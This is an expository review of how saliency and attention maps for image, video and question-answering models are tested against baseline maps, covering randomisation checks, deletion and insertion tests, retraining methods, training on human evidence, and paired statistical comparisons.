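In the preprint of the same paper, Binder and colleagues (2022) recommend using the similarity score only to test whether randomisation affects the map, not to rank the methods that pass. The published version adds that researchers who tune a method on this test may end up choosing noisier maps.

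### Two repaired versions

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair the test, which it calls the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT).

*Smooth MPRT* starts randomising at the bottom layer, so that learned features can't pass up into the random layers. It also removes some of the noise by averaging the maps over about 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing them. Similarity rose strongly for gradient methods and hardly changed for guided backpropagation, as one would expect if noise had been helping the gradient methods. But the largest gap between methods shrank by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet, so this kind of noise explains only a small part of the gap.

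*Efficient MPRT* doesn't measure similarity. It randomises the whole network at once and compares how varied the values in the two maps are:

score = (H(random) − H(trained)) / H(trained), with H = −sum of p(i) × log p(i).

H is calculated from a histogram of the map's values, where p(i) is the share of values in bin i. Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to give a less informative map with more varied values, so a positive score is good. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses this version for classifiers of satellite and aerial images.

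This version no longer gives noise a high score. A map of fresh noise has equally varied values before and after randomisation, so it scores about 0, whereas in the original test it would get nearly the best possible result. However, H doesn't depend on where the values are. If randomisation moved a bright patch from a dog to an empty corner, the score would be 0, the same as for a map that hadn't changed. It therefore makes sense to report a similarity measure as well.

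### What a pass or a failure still shows

The critics accept that a map should change when the model's behaviour does. If randomising every layer leaves a map unchanged, the map can't be evidence of what this network learned, at least on these pictures. The method that produced it may still work on another task. If only the top layers are randomised, a similar map may be correct, so one should first check how much the output changed.

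A pass rules out only a map that ignores the weights. The map may still be noisy or mark the wrong places.

The random network's maps are also worth scoring against the human evidence. Suppose the trained model's maps put 45% of their weight on the evidence, the random network's maps put 40% there, and a uniform map puts 15%. Training then accounts for only 5 points of the trained model's 30-point lead over the uniform map. The other 25 come from the picture, the network design and the explanation method.

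### Fixed maps in the same tests

In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) included a centre map and a random map in their tests of explanations for video classifiers. Their method, also called READ, explains VideoMamba, a network that processes the patches of all frames in sequence and keeps a running summary. They compared it with integrated gradients, Layer-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and MambaLRP (a version of layer-wise relevance propagation).

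They scored localisation on 300 clips of people handling objects, with boxes around the hands and objects. For the weight test, they randomised all the weights and measured the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. For the class test, they correlated the map for the predicted class with the map for the second-ranked class.

| Map | Highest point inside a box | Correlation after randomising weights | Correlation between classes |
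|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The centre map's highest point was inside a box as often as integrated gradients' was, and more often than Layer-CAM's. The two correlations of 1.00 are guaranteed, because a fixed map does not depend on the weights or the class. They show that a map can localise fairly well and still fail both tests completely. Localising is easier here because the boxes are large, and the random map put 49% of its weight inside them.

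The random map fails only because Trędowicz and colleagues used the same one for every model and class. If they had drawn a new one each time, its correlations would have been about 0, as good as the best real method's. Binder and colleagues describe this problem with noise.

Noise may also have helped integrated gradients, which had the lowest correlations in both tests but only tied with the centre map on localisation. Its brightest cells were the most scattered of the four methods. Only 51% were next to another bright cell, compared with 77% to 90% for the other three.

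The weight test can't replace the class test. Layer-CAM's maps changed almost completely when the weights were random, but stayed similar when the class changed. The class test's result also depends on which second class is used. MambaLRP's maps for the predicted class and the runner-up correlated at 0.70, but the correlation was only −0.09 when the second class was random. A runner-up is often a similar action that may depend on the same evidence, so a high correlation there is not necessarily a fault. Layer-CAM's correlation was about 0.70 in both cases, and shared evidence is less likely to explain it when the second class is random.

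On another set of videos, Trędowicz and colleagues checked whether the frame with the most weight fell within the annotated step of a procedure. It did in only 7% of clips for the centre map, compared with about 50% for the random map. This is probably because the centre map is identical in every frame, so all the frames tie, and software that picks the first one will usually miss the step. Picking a tied frame at random would bring the centre map to about 50% too.

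### Replacing attention with uniform weights

The weights in an attention map are part of the model's computation, so researchers can replace them and see whether the model still works. Researchers first debated this test for language models, where the map covers words. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reviews the debate.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found no consistent correlation between attention weights and two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and the other on removing the word. They also shuffled the attention weights of trained models, and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output nearly the same. They found many such alternatives.

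In one example, a model reads that John and Sandra each travelled to the garden, in separate sentences, and is asked "Where is Sandra?" It attends to "garden" in the sentence about Sandra, but moving that attention to "garden" in the sentence about John hardly changes the output. The example is weaker than it looks because both sentences contain the right answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that such results mean little if the model doesn't need attention for the task. They checked this with a uniform-weights test:

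1. Train the model with attention as usual and record its accuracy.
2. Fix the attention on each of the n words at 1/n and train the model again.
3. Compare the two accuracies.

Retraining matters because the rest of the model has adapted to the learned attention. Without retraining, replacing that attention could lower accuracy just because the other parts receive unfamiliar input. If the retrained model did about as well as the original, Wiegreffe and Pinter did not use the dataset to judge whether attention explains predictions.

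Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had found new weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that any one model would produce them all. They therefore trained a complete adversarial model for each dataset to give similar outputs with different attention. These models did so, but their weights were closer to the originals than Jain and Wallace's were. When Wiegreffe and Pinter used the weights to average the words in a simpler network, the original weights gave better results than the adversarial ones, so they evidently contained useful information about the words.

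Jain and Wallace showed that different attention maps can be compatible with the same output, so a map can't be read as a unique account of how the model reached that output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this but showed that learned attention can carry information that the alternative maps lack. Attention's low correlations with other importance measures are weaker evidence for either side, because they count against attention only if those measures are right. Chaszczewicz cites later work by Neely and colleagues, who found that such measures often disagree with each other too.

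If accuracy doesn't fall in the uniform-weights test, the task can be done without selective attention, though the original model may still have used it. If accuracy does fall, selective attention helps on the task as a whole, but the map for any one input may still be misleading.

The test would suit the two captioning models of Christian and colleagues whose attention was spread almost evenly over the picture. Fixing their attention at 1/196 per cell would probably hurt their performance little. If so, their rank correlation with human gaze would be poor evidence that they needed to attend to the places people looked at. Large vision-language models are harder to test because they use attention in every layer to move information around. Making all of it uniform would probably ruin the model, whatever any one map shows. A more informative test would fix only the heads that supply the map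 and retrain the rest.

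## Testing whether the highlighted evidence affects the answer

A map can change with both the question and the model's weights and still highlight regions that don't affect the answer. Deletion tests check for this, and they need baseline maps as much as localisation scores do.

### The deletion test

1. Record the model's score for its answer on the intact picture.
2. Rank the regions of the picture by their weight in the map.
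3. Replace the highest-ranked region with a *fill value*, such as plain grey or a blurred copy of the region, and record the score again.
4. Continue down the ranking and average the drops in score over all the steps.

mean drop = (1/K) × sum over k of (f(x) − f(x with the top k regions filled))

Here f is the model's score for the answer and K is the number of steps. Some papers instead report the area under the falling curve, where lower is better. The *insertion test*, by contrast, starts from a picture made entirely of fill and restores the regions in order of importance, so a larger area is better.

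Almost any deletion lowers the score, so a drop by itself is weak evidence. Suppose a model gives "tennis" a score of 0.90, and filling the fifth of the picture that the explanation ranks highest lowers this to 0.30. If filling a random fifth lowers the score to 0.50 and filling the central fifth lowers it to 0.35, the explanation beats the random map by 0.20 but the centre map by only 0.05. The centre map does well because the player is usually in the middle.

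The baseline should also delete areas of a similar shape. If an explanation removes one solid patch and a random map removes scattered pixels, the pixels around each small hole still show roughly what was there. The random map then causes a smaller drop for a reason unrelated to importance. A simple additional baseline is the same method's map for a different picture, which is just as patchy as the explanation but contains no information about the picture being tested.

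### How the fill value changes the result

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that the choice of fill can decide which method wins. (The "baseline" in their title is the fill value, not a baseline map.) The problem already arises in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel's value x(i) by a weight w(i) and adds up the results. Replacing pixel i with the value v lowers the score by

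drop = w(i) × (x(i) − v).

Suppose a bright pixel has value 0.9 and weight 1, and a dark pixel has value 0.1 and weight −2. The dark pixel supports the answer by being dark, so a black fill can't remove its evidence. With a black fill (v = 0), the drops are 0.9 for the bright pixel and −0.2 for the dark one, so a good map should rank the bright pixel first. With a grey fill (v = 0.5), the drops are 0.4 and 0.8, and the order reverses.

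Picard and colleagues prove that with a black fill, the best ranking for a linear model is by weight times pixel value. Integrated gradients produces this ranking, and so does *occlusion*, which covers one region at a time and records the drop. They also analyse a fill that adds random noise to the pixel instead of replacing it. In that case only the weight matters, so a different ranking is best. (They name plain gradients as optimal here. But noise between 0 and 1 brightens pixels on average, so the score actually falls fastest when the pixels with the most negative weights go first, which is the reverse of that order. The best ranking still depends on the fill.)

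Deep networks have the same problem. Picard and colleagues applied more than 15 saliency methods to an ImageNet classifier and varied the fill, using options such as constant colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion test's ranking of the methods changed a lot from one fill to the next. A researcher who tries several fills and reports only one could therefore make a favoured method look better than it is.

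The insertion test gave much steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues argue that this does not make it a better test. They measured how far each altered picture was from the nearest training picture in the model's internal features. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from pictures very unlike the training data. Insertion starts with nothing but fill, so it favours maps that quickly restore a picture the model can recognise. The deletion test gets most of its score from pictures that are still largely intact.

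An ideal fill would remove all the information in a region without making the picture look strange to the model. None of the existing fills that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and those that removed more information generally produced stranger pictures. Most fills also weren't neutral, because the model often predicted some class confidently even when the whole picture was fill.

Using an image generator to paint in a realistic background doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow around it. The map correctly highlights the snow, the generator replaces it with more snow, and the score hardly changes. Picard and colleagues instead optimise a fill image so that the features entering the model's last layer are close to zero. This fill achieved a better compromise than the existing ones, but researchers have to make a new one for every model.

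Until there is a better fill, the safest approach is to run the test with at least two quite different fills and require the explanation to beat the baseline maps with each.

### Retraining on the altered pictures

An earlier way to handle altered pictures that differ from the training data was to retrain the model on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced this method, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They filled the highest-ranked pixels of every training and test picture with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on pictures with the same fill, the altered test pictures resemble its training data.

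On ImageNet, the original network classified 76.68% of intact pictures correctly. With a random 90% of the pixels filled, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The altered pictures still contained plenty of information that the original network couldn't use.

Removing inputs without retraining the model can give misleading results. Hooker and colleagues showed this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the useless inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would for a good ranking, but when they retrained the model, it didn't fall until all 12 useless inputs had been removed.

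They then tested 18 versions of saliency methods on three collections of photographs, with a random map and an edge filter as baselines. After retraining, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random map and no better than the edge filter. Without retraining, all three had seemed to work. Averaging the squared gradients over noisy copies of the picture clearly beat both baselines, as did taking the variance of the gradients over those copies.

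ROAR has a serious drawback as a test of faithfulness because it evaluates a new network instead of the one being explained. If a picture contains two equally good clues and the original model used only one, a faithful map will highlight that one. The retrained network can learn the other, so its accuracy won't fall.

The fixed fill is a problem here too, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) cites several studies that object to it. A grey hole in the shape of a bird can reveal that the picture shows a bird, and the retrained network can learn to use that clue. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding where a dataset's information lies than to judging a map of one particular model.

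### Seventeen maps for one detector

Kuturin and colleagues ran deletion and localisation tests on maps for their detector of AI-generated photographs. They used 200 real photographs in which an AI tool had changed one part, and 60 that were entirely generated. They deleted regions by blurring them and compared 17 maps, including the centre map and the edge map, with a map of random values. They counted a map as beating the random one if the 95% interval for its advantage lay entirely above zero.

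Twelve maps beat the random map on the edited photographs, and eight did on the generated ones. The centre and edge maps did not beat it on either set. This table shows selected results. The deletion columns show how much more the detector's raw output dropped, on average, than it did with the random map. Pixel precision is per-pixel average precision.

| Map | Deletion, edited | Deletion, generated | Pixel precision, edited | Pointing game, edited |
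|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.075 |
| Centre | 0.037 (not significant) | −0.058 | 0.462 | 0.560 |
| Edge | 0.015 (not significant) | −0.037 (not significant) | 0.380 | 0.650 |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 | 0.605 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 0.360 | 0.420 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.466 | 0.440 |
| Pool decomposition | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.138 | 0.240 |
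| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (not significant) | −0.016 (not significant) | 0.183 | 0.205 |

(Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers. Region ensemble and pool decomposition are the researchers' own methods. The former combines three maps over connected areas of similar pixels, and the latter works from the network's final pooling step.)

Deleting the regions that the edge map and the centre map highlight did not affect the detector significantly more than deleting random regions, although both baselines would look like excellent explanations if judged by localisation alone. The edge map had the highest pointing-game score of all the maps that the researchers could score on every picture. The centre map had a pixel precision of 0.462, almost equal to the best score of 0.466, from region ensemble.

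Pool decomposition showed the opposite mismatch. It beat the random map in both deletion tests but had lower pixel precision.

On the generated photographs, deleting the centre had significantly less effect than deleting random regions. The traces of generation are presumably spread over the whole picture, so they need not be strongest in the centre.

The reference masks in this study mark the region that each editing tool was told to change. Nobody was asked where the evidence lay, so the localisation scores don't measure agreement with people. The tools also sometimes altered pixels outside the mask. The median share of the altered area that lay outside it was 34.5% for one tool and about 1% or less for the other two. A faithful map could therefore correctly highlight pixels outside the mask.

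Occlusion had a built-in advantage in the deletion test because it made its map in almost the same way, by blurring patches and recording the effect on the detector. The results may also depend on the fill. On an earlier version of the detector, changing the fill from a blur to the average colour reversed the sign of the advantage for the maps based on connected regions. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat this check on the final detector.

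The random map used as the reference for deletion was also not always the strongest baseline. On the edited photographs, the centre map's estimated advantage over the random map was 0.037, although the interval ran from −0.055 to 0.098. Four of the twelve successful maps beat the random map by 0.045 to 0.065, which is less than 0.03 above the centre map's advantage, so they may not beat the centre map.

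The earlier detector hardly responded to the evidence. It classified 96 out of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map did measurably better than the random one. If the edit barely affected the output, deleting it can't change the output much. The same maps did much better on a detector that responded more often, so the failure does not show that the methods were bad.

### Better localisation without better faithfulness

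Akter and colleagues trained a brain scan classifier to produce consistent maps. The training rewarded the classifier when the map of a flipped scan matched the flipped map of the original and differed from the maps of other scans. Although training did not use the radiologists' outlines, the share of scans with the map's peak inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of the map's weight inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Faithfulness did not improve consistently.

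The three faithfulness tests disagreed:

| Test | Ordinary training | With consistent maps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | better |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | worse |
| Removal of larger regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | none |

The researchers divided the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn. The insertion and deletion scores had standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07 across the groups, so a change of 0.05 is small, at less than one standard deviation.

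The results by tumour type are harder to interpret without baseline maps. With ordinary training, the maps for pituitary tumours rarely peaked inside the outline, and they had by far the best deletion score (0.07) but the worst insertion score (0.43). Meningiomas had the opposite pattern, with the best insertion score (0.96) and the worst deletion score (0.69). The deletion score for pituitary tumours would make sense if the classifier relied on the tumour's surroundings and the maps correctly highlighted them, but their insertion score doesn't fit that explanation as well.

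Another explanation is that the classifier tends to predict "meningioma" whenever a scan is heavily altered. The score for a pituitary tumour would then fall quickly and the score for a meningioma would stay high, whichever regions the map highlighted. Repeating the tests with a random map would show whether this is happening.

Baseline maps would also make the comparison between the two classifiers fairer. One classifier may be more sensitive to the removal of any region, which would change its deletion score even if its maps were no more faithful. Subtracting each classifier's score for a random map would remove most of this difference.

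### Training models on human evidence

Some researchers train models directly on human evidence, hoping the models will learn to use it. They often test these models on VQA-CP, a version of a standard question-answering dataset in which the common answers differ between the training and test sets. For example, the most common answer to questions about sports may be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. A model that guesses from the question alone does badly, so better accuracy looks like a sign that the model has started to use the picture.

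Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, trained a model that receives each picture as a set of regions found by an object detector. They ranked the regions by their importance to the model, measured by the gradient of the correct answer's score, and again by how strongly people had uncovered them in the VQA-HAT maps. Their method, HINT, penalizes the model for every pair of regions whose order differs between the two rankings. HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73% with human maps for only 6% of the data.

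Applying the same penalty to the model's attention weights had no such effect, and accuracy stayed at 39.37%. To explain this, Selvaraju and colleagues masked regions one at a time and measured how the output changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights. Even if a model attends to the right region, its later layers may not use the information there. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that HINT, by contrast, makes the network use the regions that people marked.

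Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a model can respond to the right object even when its answer is wrong. Asked what a man is eating, their original model focused on a banana but answered "hot dog", a much more common answer in the training data. Their method strengthens the key object's influence on the correct answer and penalises its influence on wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one.

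Self-critical reasoning reached 49.5% on VQA-CP when the key objects came from people's written justifications, and 49.1% when they came from the VQA-HAT maps. It still reached 48.5% when the key objects were those named in the question and the answer, with no extra human evidence. The human evidence therefore added at most one percentage point.

### Similar gains from random regions

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the choice of regions mattered. They trained the same model with both methods, but replaced the human importance scores with inverted scores, which favour the least relevant regions, or with random ones. The random scores were drawn once or redrawn for every pass through the training data. This table shows accuracy on the VQA-CP test questions, averaged over five training runs.

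| Regions used in training | HINT | Self-critical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant, based on human evidence | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn each time | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Each method gained eight or nine points, and replacing the human evidence changed the result by at most 0.2 points. No difference between versions of the same method was statistically significant.

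Shrestha and colleagues think the extra penalties work by making the model forget which answers were common in training. Consistent with this, accuracy on the training questions dropped from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. Accuracy also fell on the ordinary version of the dataset, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, from 64.4% to between 59% and 62%. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a slight gain on that version, but they also continued ordinary training on the questions without human maps.

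Shrestha and colleagues then tried a penalty that doesn't depend on regions and pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying it to 1% of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 48.9%.

The results by question type fit this explanation. With human evidence, HINT raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions answered with a number and from 47.2% to 47.5% on the rest. "No" was the more common answer in training, and "yes" was more common in the test, so a model could gain a lot just by answering "no" less often.

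Human evidence had some effect on the maps. The rank correlation between the model's gradients and the human maps rose from 0.01 to 0.10 with HINT, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for random regions. Even then, only 30% of the correct answers had their most influential region among the three that people considered most relevant.

Although the totals were equal, the results differed by question type. For self-critical reasoning, random regions gave higher accuracy than human evidence on yes-or-no questions (74.7% against 70.3%), but lower accuracy on questions that were neither yes-or-no nor numerical (45.1% against 48.0%). Human evidence may therefore have helped where the picture matters more, but any benefit was modest, since the original model already scored 47.2% on those questions.

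### When human evidence does help

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accept this criticism of the earlier methods but show that annotated regions can be useful in training. Their method combines the usual penalty on the gradients with training on pictures with some objects deleted. The model has to answer correctly from the relevant objects alone, and to be uncertain when given only the irrelevant ones. This trains the model's behaviour as well as its saliency map, and it means that the training data includes pictures with deleted objects.

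The table shows accuracy on test questions with a different mix of answers from the training questions.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Answers, with random objects deleted | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT's penalty | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random regions | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

The gain disappears with random regions, but that control is a little too easy to beat because it trains the model to answer from objects that may not contain the evidence. Deleting random objects without marking any as relevant is a fairer comparison. VisFIS beats the better of the first two rows by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.1 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT. Only VQA-HAT contains regions that people uncovered to answer the questions, while the other two datasets derive the relevant objects from how the questions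 were generated.

Ying and colleagues also checked when agreement with the annotated regions correlates with correct answers. They grouped the maps by faithfulness, as measured by deletion tests. Among the most faithful maps, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% at the lowest agreement to about 90% at the highest. Among the least faithful, agreement was almost unrelated to correctness. This is good evidence that localisation scores are more informative for maps that pass a faithfulness test.

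Earlier methods may also have failed partly because of their data. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) found that only 30% of the training questions in its GQA experiments came with all the visual information needed to answer them. If the object detector misses a desk or misidentifies its material, training the model to rely on that region won't help it answer a question about the desk.

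### Rewarding attention in a current model

Berger and colleagues included similar controls when they rewarded a vision-language model for attending to the regions named in its own reasoning. One control rewarded attention to a fixed central rectangle, to test whether the benefit comes merely from drawing attention away from the border, where these models attend too much. Another rewarded attention to objects named in the question, and a third used the same training without an attention reward. The researchers averaged scores over 25 benchmarks.

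| Regions rewarded | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Named in the model's reasoning | 64.26 |
| Fixed central rectangle | 63.39 |
| Named in the question | 63.33 |
| None | 63.47 |

Rewarding the central rectangle didn't help, so a general shift towards the middle can't explain the result. But the full method scored only 0.87 points higher than the rectangle version and 0.79 higher than the version with no attention reward. It beat the version without the reward on 16 benchmarks and scored lower on nine. If we treat the benchmarks as a random sample, the 0.79-point gap has a standard error of about 0.38 and a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 1.6. This doesn't include variation between training runs, which could easily matter for a gap of this size.

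Berger and colleagues also trained the model with an earlier method, Saliency-R1, that rewards attention to boxes drawn by people. The model's mean score was 63.6, practically the same as the 63.5 without an attention reward.

Even if the gain of 0.79 points is real, it doesn't show that the model relies more on the regions it names. With the text held fixed, the share of attention on those regions rose only from 0.612 to 0.621 across all heads in the layer used for the reward. A more direct test would delete the named regions from the picture and compare the drop in the answer's score with the drop from deleting equally large regions elsewhere. This test would be run on the model before and after training, using the same text both times.

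## Deciding whether a map has beaten its baselines

Suppose an explanation map averages 0.40 on a measure and the strongest baseline averages 0.35. That lead may reflect real information in the explanation map, but it may also come from a lucky sample of pictures or from tuning that the baseline didn't get. The averages also don't show whether the explanation map did much better than the baseline on some pictures and much worse on others.

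### Comparing picture by picture

1. For each picture, subtract the baseline's score from the explanation's score.
2. Group the pictures that are not independent of each other, such as photographs of one scene or scans of one patient, and average the differences within each group.
3. Draw groups at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, and average their differences. Repeat this about 2,000 times.
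4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages. The explanation has beaten the baseline if the whole range lies above zero.

This is a *paired bootstrap*. Pairing helps because some pictures are easy for every map. Suppose both maps' scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 over 200 pictures and correlate at 0.7. The 95% interval for a lead of 0.05 runs from about 0.02 to 0.08 with pairing, but from about −0.01 to 0.11 without it, in which case the lead could be due to chance. For the same reason, two maps can differ reliably even when the intervals around their separate averages overlap.

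The strongest baseline can change with the measure. The centre map had the highest pixel precision of the baselines on Kuturin and colleagues' edited photographs, but the edge map scored highest in the pointing game. Choosing the strongest baseline by its score on the test pictures slightly favours the baseline, which makes a false claim that the explanation beat it less likely. One can also require the explanation to beat every baseline separately. This needs no correction for the number of baselines, because beating one of them by chance isn't enough.

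An explanation may still be better than the baseline when the interval includes zero. With 20 pictures, the interval in the example would run from about −0.05 to 0.15, which is compatible with a large lead.

### Pictures that are not independent

Near-duplicates make an interval too narrow. Suppose 100 patients have four scans each, and the differences for scans of the same patient correlate at 0.5. The 400 scans then carry as much information as 400 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 160 independent ones, so the correct interval is about 1.6 times as wide as one that treats every scan as separate.

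Kuturin and colleagues measured this effect on their full set of 368 edited photographs, which came from 217 scenes. Seven of the photographs came from the same scene. Resampling scenes instead of photographs widened the intervals by 5% to 64%, depending on the map and the measure.

Using scenes rather than photographs as the units also changed one conclusion. On small edits, one of their methods scored 0.082 below the centre map when photographs were the units, with an interval from −0.147 to −0.017. The deficit fell to 0.074 when scenes were the units, and the interval just included zero (−0.150 to 0.001).

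Dependence can also come from people. Christian and colleagues tested whether LSTM decoders match human gaze better than transformer decoders. Their main test averages over viewers to get one difference per photograph, then randomly flips the signs of the 200 differences 10,000 times. If the decoders were equally good, random flips would often produce an average as large as the real one. The average differences were 0.70 to 1.18 standard deviations, or 10 to 17 standard errors.

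A second analysis in the same paper uses 38,956 scores, one for each combination of person, photograph and model, and finds a decoder effect of 107 standard errors. That figure greatly overstates the certainty, because scores for the same photograph are not independent. Up to 27 people looked at each photograph for the same task, and the analysis compares all their gaze maps with a single map from the model. If that map is a poor one for the photograph, all their scores drop together. The conclusion holds under either analysis, but a smaller effect might not have held under the stricter one.

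### Correcting for the number of methods

A researcher who tests 20 worthless methods with 95% intervals can expect one interval to exclude zero by chance. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. Holm's method, which Christian and colleagues used, is a little less strict. It applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, divides the 5% by one fewer for each p-value after that, and stops at the first one that misses its threshold.

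Kuturin and colleagues compared 13 maps from their earlier detector with a random map on edited and on generated photographs, for a total of 26 tests. Two intervals lay above zero, which they attribute to chance. If the tests were independent and no map was better than random, two or more such results would occur about one time in seven.

Their results for the newer detector are more robust. Among the maps that beat the random map in its deletion tests, the smallest lead was 0.045, or about 3.3 standard errors, which is enough to survive a correction for all 34 comparisons. However, this run treated every edited photograph as independent. If resampling by scene widened the interval by a quarter, the lead would be only 2.6 standard errors. The interval would still exclude zero, but the lead would not pass the corrected threshold.

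### Choosing an attention head

A large vision-language model has hundreds of attention heads, and reporting the one that best matches people inflates the score. If 784 heads were equally good and each was measured with an independent standard error of 0.01, the best-looking head would score about 0.03 too high by chance. With a tenth as many pictures, the inflation would be about three times as large.

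Christian and colleagues avoided this by splitting their 200 photographs into five parts. They chose the best head on four parts, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served once as the test. They also estimated that choosing on the test photographs would have inflated the scores by at most 0.003, or about one point of the human ceiling.

The inflation was small because the best head usually stood out. In six of the eight combinations of model and task, the same head was best all five times, and in another, one head was best four times. In the last, the best head changed more often, but the top two differed by less than 0.001, so choosing between them made little difference. The inflation may not be as small in a study with fewer pictures or more similar heads.

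Choosing the head on different pictures from those used to score it removes the advantage of luck, but not that of searching many heads. A fair control is to run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the best head in that copy scored nearly as well, the result would be weak evidence about what the trained model learned.

### Blurring both maps

Human gaze maps are smooth, partly because researchers blur them, so sharp model maps are at a disadvantage. Christian and colleagues tried eleven amounts of blur on each model's map and again chose the best amount using separate photographs. Blurring raised the scores by 3.5 to 14.4 points of the human ceiling.

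Blurring a model's map can change whether it beats a baseline. In the task where viewers described someone's attention, the map from the model with a CNN encoder and a transformer decoder reached 74% of the ceiling without blur and 85% with its best blur. The centre map reached 74%, and the salience model GBVS reached 76% with its own best blur, so the model's map was clearly ahead of both only after blurring.

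In the task of describing the whole scene, blur raised the same design's score from 61% to 75%, still below edge strength at 80%. The order of the four trained models stayed the same in both tasks, so blur mattered more for the comparison with baselines than for the comparison between models.

Thresholds, resolution and any other settings should also be chosen from the same range of options, using the same separate pictures, for the explanation and every baseline.

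### Scores that depend on the size of the evidence

Kuturin and colleagues' best map for pixel precision, the region ensemble, scored 0.466 on edited photographs, nearly the same as the centre map's 0.462. The ensemble scored higher than the centre map on the 58 photographs with small edits (0.336 against 0.290), but lower on the eight with the largest edits (0.743 against 0.925).

They report no intervals for those groups, but they do for the earlier detector, which they tested on more photographs. The table shows the ensemble's score minus the centre map's.

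| Share of the photograph edited | Scenes | Difference in pixel precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 4 | −0.025 | −0.074 to 0.011 |
| 1% to 5% | 71 | 0.098 | 0.026 to 0.169 |
| 5% to 15% | 113 | −0.031 | −0.087 to 0.028 |
| 15% to 35% | 80 | −0.072 | −0.125 to −0.023 |
| Over 35% | 16 | −0.160 | −0.238 to −0.093 |

Very large edits almost inevitably cover the centre, so the overall result depends on how many of them the dataset contains. For small forgeries, the ensemble is a better choice than the centre map, even though their overall scores are similar.

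These groups differ in editing tool as well as edit size. One tool produced 78 of the 101 photographs with edits of 1% to 5%, and it often changed pixels outside the requested region. Comparing the groups within each tool would show whether edit size or the tool explains the reversal.

Averaging over classes can hide failures in the same way. Gumpfer and colleagues express each heart-recording score relative to chance:

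normalised score = (share inside − share for a random map) / (1 − share for a random map).

Chance scores 0, a perfect map scores 1, and a map worse than chance scores below 0. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation averaged 0.39 over the four conditions. It scored above 0.9 on two of them but −0.54 on ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply to the heart. For ischaemia, it put only 4.6% of its weight on the relevant part of the heartbeat, compared with 38.1% for random values.

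Another method averaged only 0.30 but scored at least 0.23 on every condition. Gumpfer and colleagues rank methods by their lowest score on any condition, which puts this one far ahead. That ranking makes sense for a doctor who doesn't know in advance which condition a patient has. But the lowest of four scores is noisier than their average, so reporting an interval for it matters even more.

### Missed detections and empty maps

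When a model answers wrongly, an accurate explanation may mark the wrong place, so researchers often score maps only on the pictures that the model got right. Those scores describe the maps but not the whole system. Kuturin and colleagues' detector caught only 75 of the 200 edited photographs. When they counted every miss as zero, the ensemble's pixel precision fell from 0.466 to 0.200, and the centre map's fell from 0.462 to 0.175.

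These figures also show how the maps did on the photographs that the detector caught. Dividing by the share caught, 75/200, gives 0.53 for the ensemble and 0.47 for the centre map. On the missed photographs, the ensemble must have averaged about 0.43 and the centre map 0.46. So the ensemble seems to score higher than the centre map when the detector has found something, and lower when it hasn't. A map that depends on the detector's response should behave this way, but confirming the pattern would take a paired interval for each group.

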